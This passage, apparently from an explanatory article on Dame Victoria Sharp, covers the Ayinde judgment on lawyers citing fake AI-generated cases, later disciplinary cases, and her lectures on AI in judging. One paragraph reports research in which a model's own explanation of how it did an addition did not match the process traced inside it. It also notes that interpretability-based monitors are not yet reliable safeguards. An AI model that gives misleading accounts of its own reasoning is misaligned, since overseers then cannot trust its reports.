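| Referral to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as perverting the course of justice; up to life in prison |

The court's choice of response depends on how the false material reached the court, how much time and money it wasted, how it affected the case, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. The court must weigh all this against the need to enforce standards and to keep its response proportionate.

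The most novel part of the judgment was its call for heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that every lawyer under them understood the duty. The BSB, the SRA and the Bar Council had all published warnings about AI by January 2024, and the judges concluded that guidance alone was not working. In future Hamid hearings, the court would ask whether these leaders had taken such measures.

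### Why nobody faced contempt proceedings

A court considering contempt first asks whether a contempt may have been committed, and then whether to start proceedings. Negligence, however serious, is not contempt. The case against the *Al-Haroun* solicitor failed the first test because the judges were satisfied that he had not known the citations were false. They pointed out that anyone trying to deceive Dias would not have cited to her an invented decision attributed to her.

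Sharp and Johnson found that the threshold for contempt proceedings against the barrister was met. They reasoned that either she had deliberately cited false cases or she had used AI and her sworn denial was untruthful, and that both would be contempt.

This reasoning has a gap, because if the barrister had copied from an AI summary without realising what it was, her denial would have been mistaken but honest. The judges set that explanation aside because she had produced no evidence for it and her counsel had not directly argued it. That was fair at a stage where the court had to decide only whether there may have been a contempt. At a trial, where the court would have had to be sure of her guilt, the explanation could have been a good defence.

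They went on to give five reasons for not starting proceedings:

1. Summary proceedings were a poor way to settle the disputed facts.
2. There were questions about the people who had trained and supervised her, and a case against her alone could not answer them.
3. She had already suffered public criticism and faced an investigation by her regulator.
4. She was extremely junior, apparently out of her depth, and in difficult circumstances at home and at work.
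5. The court's main concern was that lawyers should understand the consequences of unchecked AI research.

The first two reasons are strong, partly because her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision and the court had not tested either version. The fifth is weak, since a prosecution would have taught the lesson more forcefully. The judges added that their decision was not a precedent.

The judges referred the barrister to the BSB, though Ritchie had already done so and she had reported herself. They asked it to examine whether her account was truthful, the deletion of her list and her supervision. They referred the law centre's solicitor to the SRA because he had responded inadequately to a clear warning. They also referred the *Al-Haroun* solicitor and his firm to the SRA. They cleared the law centre's paralegal of any fault. They did not refer a barrister who had seen the *Al-Haroun*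 material and advised against the application, because he had not put it before the court.

This outcome looks mild beside the talk of prison, but it was stricter than Sharp's earlier practice. The only money anyone had to pay was the £4,000 Ritchie had ordered, in a case where the barrister had cited false authorities in two courts, given an explanation that a judge rejected, and deleted the evidence. In 2021 an apology and some training had been enough for experienced solicitors to avoid a referral. In 2025 the *Al-Haroun* solicitor apologised without reservation, reported himself and withdrew from litigation, and the court referred him anyway. The judges left the question of punishment to the regulators, so the force of the warning depended on what the regulators did next.

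### What the regulators and courts did next

The regulators have been slow, and neither appears to have published a decision on the barrister or the *Al-Haroun* solicitor. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears the SRA's serious cases, first dealt with a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings on 29 July 2026, in a case about a different lawyer.

In *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), a foreign lawyer registered to practise in England faced charges before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal over a conviction for employing someone who had no right to work. He filed a defence containing false and misquoted authorities, then used AI to write an email to the SRA admitting that he had used AI. The email contained more false and misquoted authorities. The tribunal cited *Ayinde* and struck him off, saying that either the conviction or the AI use would have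 been enough, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*. Nobody alleged dishonesty, so a lawyer can lose his career over false citations without intending to deceive anyone. This makes the 2025 warning seem more credible, although it is only one decision and Kumar had repeated the misconduct while admitting it.

Other courts have adopted the judgment. The immigration chamber of the Upper Tribunal, which has its own Hamid jurisdiction, used *Ayinde* as its specific guide in a decision on false citations (Upper Tribunal, 2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026) reported that the SRA would investigate two immigration solicitors after a tribunal's findings. One of them had put emails explaining Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to "improve" them.

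Large and well-funded organisations have made the same mistake. The international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA in May 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026), and three of its solicitors also face the regulator. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) describes how the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, had to account in July for two fake cases in its submissions to the High Court. The CPS cited another fictitious case a few months later. Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the court found this "unsatisfactory" but decided it had not affected the outcome.

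### How common false citations are now

The barrister Matthew Lee tracks British cases involving false citations or other errors that AI produced or may have produced. In February 2025 he knew of two or three. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) put the total at 76 by early September 2026, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) put it at 100 by the end of October. His count includes suspected and disputed cases, and how fast it grows depends partly on when he finds cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used a narrower method, searching published judgments from England and Wales for undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools. It found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

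Lee classed 64% of his entries as involving people without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and only 18% as involving lawyers or law firms acting for others. The Hamid jurisdiction is a power over lawyers. Someone arguing their own case can lose it or have to pay costs, but has no regulator or head of chambers. The measures that Sharp and Johnson demanded in *Ayinde* therefore do not reach most of the problem.

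Their remark about unreliable research described the free tools of June 2025 and is now dated. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and many can now search the web and open the judgments they cite. Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, and admitted he was wrong. But his figures do not show how often current systems invent cases, because judgments do not record AI research that was accurate, and people who cite false cases may be using old tools or ignoring the links that a newer one provides. The duty to check does not depend on the error rate, since a lawyer also has to check a trainee's work.

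By the autumn of 2026 judges were also worried about evidence produced with AI. The Upper Tribunal warned that AI's ability to generate documents could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system" (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). In a criminal case described by Bot Mutiny, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it did not change the four-year sentence.

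In 2025 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, set up a working group on the use of AI in preparing court documents. In October 2026 the council recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Such a rule would have applied to the witness statements in *Al-Haroun* but not to the five cases in *Ayinde*, which were in a barrister's grounds of claim.

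## Lectures on AI and judging, and retirement, 2025 to 2026

*Ayinde* was about lawyers who misused AI. In her last year as President, Sharp gave two lectures that addressed how far judges should use it themselves. She gave the Mayflower Lecture at the University of Plymouth, and the judiciary published the text on 19 December 2025. On 22 June 2026 she spoke at the Inner Temple about threats to judicial independence and devoted much of the second half to AI.

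### The Mayflower Lecture

In *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process*, Sharp (2025) used Sir Edward Coke, a Chief Justice under James I, to explain what she thought judges do.

In 1607 the King wanted to settle a land dispute himself. He said that law was founded on reason, and that he had reason just as the judges did. By his own account, Coke replied that cases called for "artificiall reason", meaning reason acquired through long study and experience. He later described the common law, which judges build up case by case, as the work of so many generations that no single mind could have produced it.

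Coke also held that the King had only the powers the law gave him. Sharp told her audience that the Supreme Court cited this when it ruled the 2019 prorogation unlawful, but she did not mention that the ruling overturned a decision she had made with other judges.

She took from Coke the idea that judging is a method of justification. A judge works out how the law in earlier cases applies to new facts, and publishes reasons that the losing side can attack on appeal. She said AI is a method of calculation that derives an answer from statistical patterns in its training text, without applying the law. She called it "a powerful mimic" that lacks understanding, and said that, "currently at least", it could only copy the outcomes in its data.

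This no longer holds as a general claim about AI, because calculation can evidently produce a justification. In December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, by constructing spaces that the conjecture ruled out. It had no existing answer to copy. The main result also has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone can verify the reasoning without knowing how the model found it.

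But law has nothing like Lean. No program can check an answer to the questions Sharp gave as examples: what is in a child's best interests, and whether free expression outweighs harm to someone's reputation. Her argument is better if narrowed to say that who gives an answer matters more when it depends on values and nobody can verify it independently.

### The black box and the accountability gap

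She then turned to the "black box" problem. The calculation behind an AI system's answer is spread across a vast number of numerical settings, and she said that not even the system's designers could follow it as a chain of logical steps. Asking the system to explain its answer does not help, because the explanation is a new calculation that may have nothing to do with the first.

Researchers can see some of what happens inside a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a small model made by the AI company Anthropic added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Its explanation did not match the process the researchers had traced, which supports Sharp's warning about explanations.

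Progress since then has been mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team was turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Sharp exaggerated when she called AI's workings inscrutable, but no court could yet rely on such a tool to explain to a losing party why a system had decided against them.

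She was also rather generous to judges in assuming that they should give their "actual reasons", because people are not always aware of their own. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in a 1929 article, *The Judgment Intuitive*, that he decided by hunch and worked out the justification afterwards. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German lawyers roll loaded dice to set the prosecutor's demand before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three chose about five. This was an exercise, not a real trial, but probably none of the lawyers would have given the dice as a reason for the sentence.

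Sharp had faced the problem in *Stocker*, where she and the Supreme Court disagreed about how far a dictionary had shaped the trial judge's reasoning. She quoted with approval the historian Charles Gray's description of an experienced lawyer's intuition as a refined sense of "what fits", which sounds quite like pattern recognition.

In the Crown Court, a jury of twelve can convict someone of murder without giving reasons, and it is generally a crime for jurors to reveal what they said to one another. English criminal justice relied on such verdicts long before computers, which suggests that a lack of reasons does not in itself make a decision illegitimate.

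A judge's published reasons guarantee that a named person has given them and that an appeal court can test them. That is why the stronger part of the lecture is about what some writers call the "accountability gap". Sharp asked who is responsible if a court adopts an AI system's recommendation and it is wrong: the judge, the programmers, the company or government that supplied the system, or nobody. She added that even if AI perfectly predicted what a human judge would decide, people might still object that no one was actually judging.

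Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, has since given the judiciary's formal answer in a position statement issued in October, as Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and leaves that judge fully accountable. This closes the gap in principle, provided the judge actually reviews the output.

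Sharp's last worry was about how the law develops. If AI systems decided cases, their decisions would become case law, and later systems would learn from them. She feared a "closed loop" in which the law lost touch with the people it serves.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) found that models repeatedly trained on model output get steadily worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping the original human data and adding to it can prevent this. Case law is more like the second experiment, because old judgments are kept. But, as Sharp pointed out, a system cannot learn from old judgments that society has since changed its mind. Parliament could still correct the law, and so could human appeal judges if the process still included them.

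She concluded that judges can use AI as a tool but not as a substitute where a decision calls for judgment. She said a colleague had called it a "jolly useful tool". She did not object to AI digesting documents, or to it helping with research, summaries and transcription under human oversight.

### "Without Fear or Favour"

The June lecture came a week after the Court of Appeal reversed her on Palestine Action. In *Without Fear or Favour*, Sharp (2026) began with older threats to judges, such as political attacks and online abuse, and said that no sensible judge wants immunity from criticism. She then turned to AI and asked what would happen if judges stayed in charge but came to depend on it. The question bears on her own answer in Plymouth, which was human oversight.

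One danger is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system that seems technical and neutral. Sharp was less worried about crude mistakes than about "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". The colleague she had quoted in Plymouth was presumably Birss, who told a Law Society conference in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. He called it "jolly useful", but said he could tell the paragraph was right because he already knew the answer. The danger is much greater for a judge who does not.

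In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received a computed score of each offender's risk of reoffending. The scores influenced sentences, but judges often departed from the recommendations, particularly to be lenient to young offenders. This is mildly reassuring, but a score is probably easier to resist than a well-written paragraph, because the judge can see that it is somebody else's opinion.

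Her other main concern was "system capture", the risk that courts would come to rely on a few commercial systems that they could not inspect and that suppliers could change without anyone noticing. Prompts would become standard, then summaries, then risk scores and finally outcomes. Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence* presented this as a warning about Big Tech, but Sharp was also concerned about the government. She said a system that the executive buys may "without impropriety" reflect the executive's priorities. She had good reason to raise this, because in England and Wales the Ministry of Justice runs the courts' administration and ministers are regularly defendants in the Administrative Court.

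She offered no evidence that capture had begun. Judges already depend to some extent on a single supplier, Microsoft, whose Copilot Chat has been on their work computers since 2025. Rose reported that the October position statement limits judges to approved tools that keep data in the United Kingdom, have business-grade data protection and cannot access the web. Those rules protect confidential papers but would not help a court that could no longer manage without its supplier.

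### The backlog, weak applications and fake evidence

Sharp still thought it "would be irresponsible not to use AI", given the delays in the Crown Court. She said the court had 80,203 open cases at the end of December 2025, more than double the 2019 figure, and that 21,002 of them had been open for a year or more. She thought AI could help with scheduling hearings, transcription, translation and sorting through evidence, which would give judges more time to decide cases.

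She feared that ministers would treat AI as a replacement for public money. She cited a House of Lords committee's finding that government funding for the courts service was 21% lower in real terms in 2019–20 than in 2010–11. Software is meant to get through more cases without the cost of more judges, courtrooms and legal aid. If its buyers care mainly about speed, it may steer parties towards settling, or towards a decision on paper when they needed a hearing.

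Her distinction between support and decision is hard to maintain for triage. She listed triaging cases among the helpful uses, then warned about software that ranks their urgency. Triage is largely ranking by urgency, and for someone facing eviction, a lower place on the list may decide the case. She said the criteria "matter profoundly", but did not say who should set them.

She was also worried about AI's effect on what people send to the courts. She welcomed its use in helping people understand their rights and draft documents, but she reported a "boom" in lengthy applications from people without lawyers, and sometimes from poorly qualified advisers. Many were legally weak, and a judge had to read every one. She gave no figures. If she is right, the time judges save by using AI is partly offset by the time they spend reading applications written with it.

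Fake evidence troubled her more. Courts are used to testing whether a document or recording is genuine, but forging one convincingly used to take skill. She said an ordinary litigant with a smartphone might now be able to fake a voicemail or CCTV clip. Once everyone knows that fakes are easy to make, a party can also dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated.

This had happened on a small scale before the current systems existed. In 2020 Byron James, a family lawyer, described a custody case in which the mother produced a recording of the father making threats. James's team obtained the original file and showed that someone had altered the recording. The usual methods worked, but they relied on the father having lawyers who knew to ask for the file, and many people in the family courts have no lawyer.

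Sharp listed existing safeguards and said more would be needed. One safeguard she mentioned in both lectures was the EU's AI Act. It treats systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, but it does not apply in the United Kingdom. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

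### Sir Geoffrey Vos and other replies

Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls until the end of October 2026, was the senior judge best known for his optimism about AI. Baroness Carr recalled that he "spoke enthusiastically" of AI before most people were using the term (New Law Journal, *Sir Geoffrey Vos announces retirement*, 2026). In a speech to the Law Society of Scotland in June 2023, Vos predicted that machines might at some stage take some decisions, at first very minor ones. He said the parties must know which decisions a machine had taken and must always be able to appeal to a human judge. He thought people might come to trust machines with commercial and compensation disputes sooner than many expected, but would probably never accept them deciding on the welfare of children.

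Vos and Sharp agreed about cases involving children but differed about money claims. On small claims, Vos has the stronger argument. A builder chasing an unpaid invoice might well prefer a machine's decision this week to a judge's next year. A right of appeal to a human addresses much of the accountability gap, but it does less about system capture, because the appeal judge may be using the same software.

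Vos also saw a legal obstacle. In a 2024 speech that Sharp quoted in Plymouth, he pointed out that data protection law gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, so an AI judgment might arguably have no effect. By June, Sharp was describing that rule's replacement in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relies more on safeguards, such as the rights to contest an automated decision and to have a human step in. This is quite close to what Vos had proposed.

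The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg reported the June lecture at length in *Intelligence v Independence*. One reader thought Sharp had described the failings of present systems, most of which engineers could fix, and suggested using AI to check draft judgments for missed authorities, inconsistencies and bias. This is a good suggestion, partly because a judge who has written a draft has already done her own reasoning, which reduces the risk of automation bias. But better engineering will not prevent system capture, because courts will find it harder to do without the software as it improves.

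Malcolm Fowler, a retired criminal advocate, proposed that panels of people from several disciplines examine each new system before the courts adopt it. He sits on a panel that does this for policing in the West Midlands, and called the work "hard though rewarding".

### Retirement and successor

Sharp announced on 14 January 2026 that she would retire that October. She was about to turn 70 and could have stayed until 75. Vos's retirement became public the same day, and the President of the Family Division was leaving too. Carr said the judiciary was "losing giants", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lady Chief Justice’s annual press conference 2026* (2026).

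On 15 July Sharp discussed her career in public with Kirsty Brimelow KC, the Chair of the Bar. The Bar Council (2026), which hosted the event, listed topics including the difficulties of being a woman in law, televising court proceedings and the future role of AI in the courts.

Her last day in office was 30 September 2026. Sir Mark Warby succeeded her on 1 October, the same day the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published the news of her retirement. In November, the Bar's magazine, Counsel, ran as its *Cover Story* her interview with Anthony Inglese about her career, her reforms and the future of justice.

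Warby's background is much like hers. He was a media barrister at 5RB, the rival to her old chambers, became a QC a year after her, and ran the High Court's Media and Communications List before joining the Court of Appeal in 2021. His job is smaller than hers was, because a new Business and Property Division is taking over the Commercial Court, the Technology and Construction Court and the Admiralty Court, which deals with shipping disputes. Rozenberg, in *Top judges announced*, thought this made the presidency more attractive to a judge who, like Sharp, came from media law rather than commercial law. The King's Bench Division remains the High Court's largest division and keeps the Administrative Court, where she heard most of her best-known cases as President.
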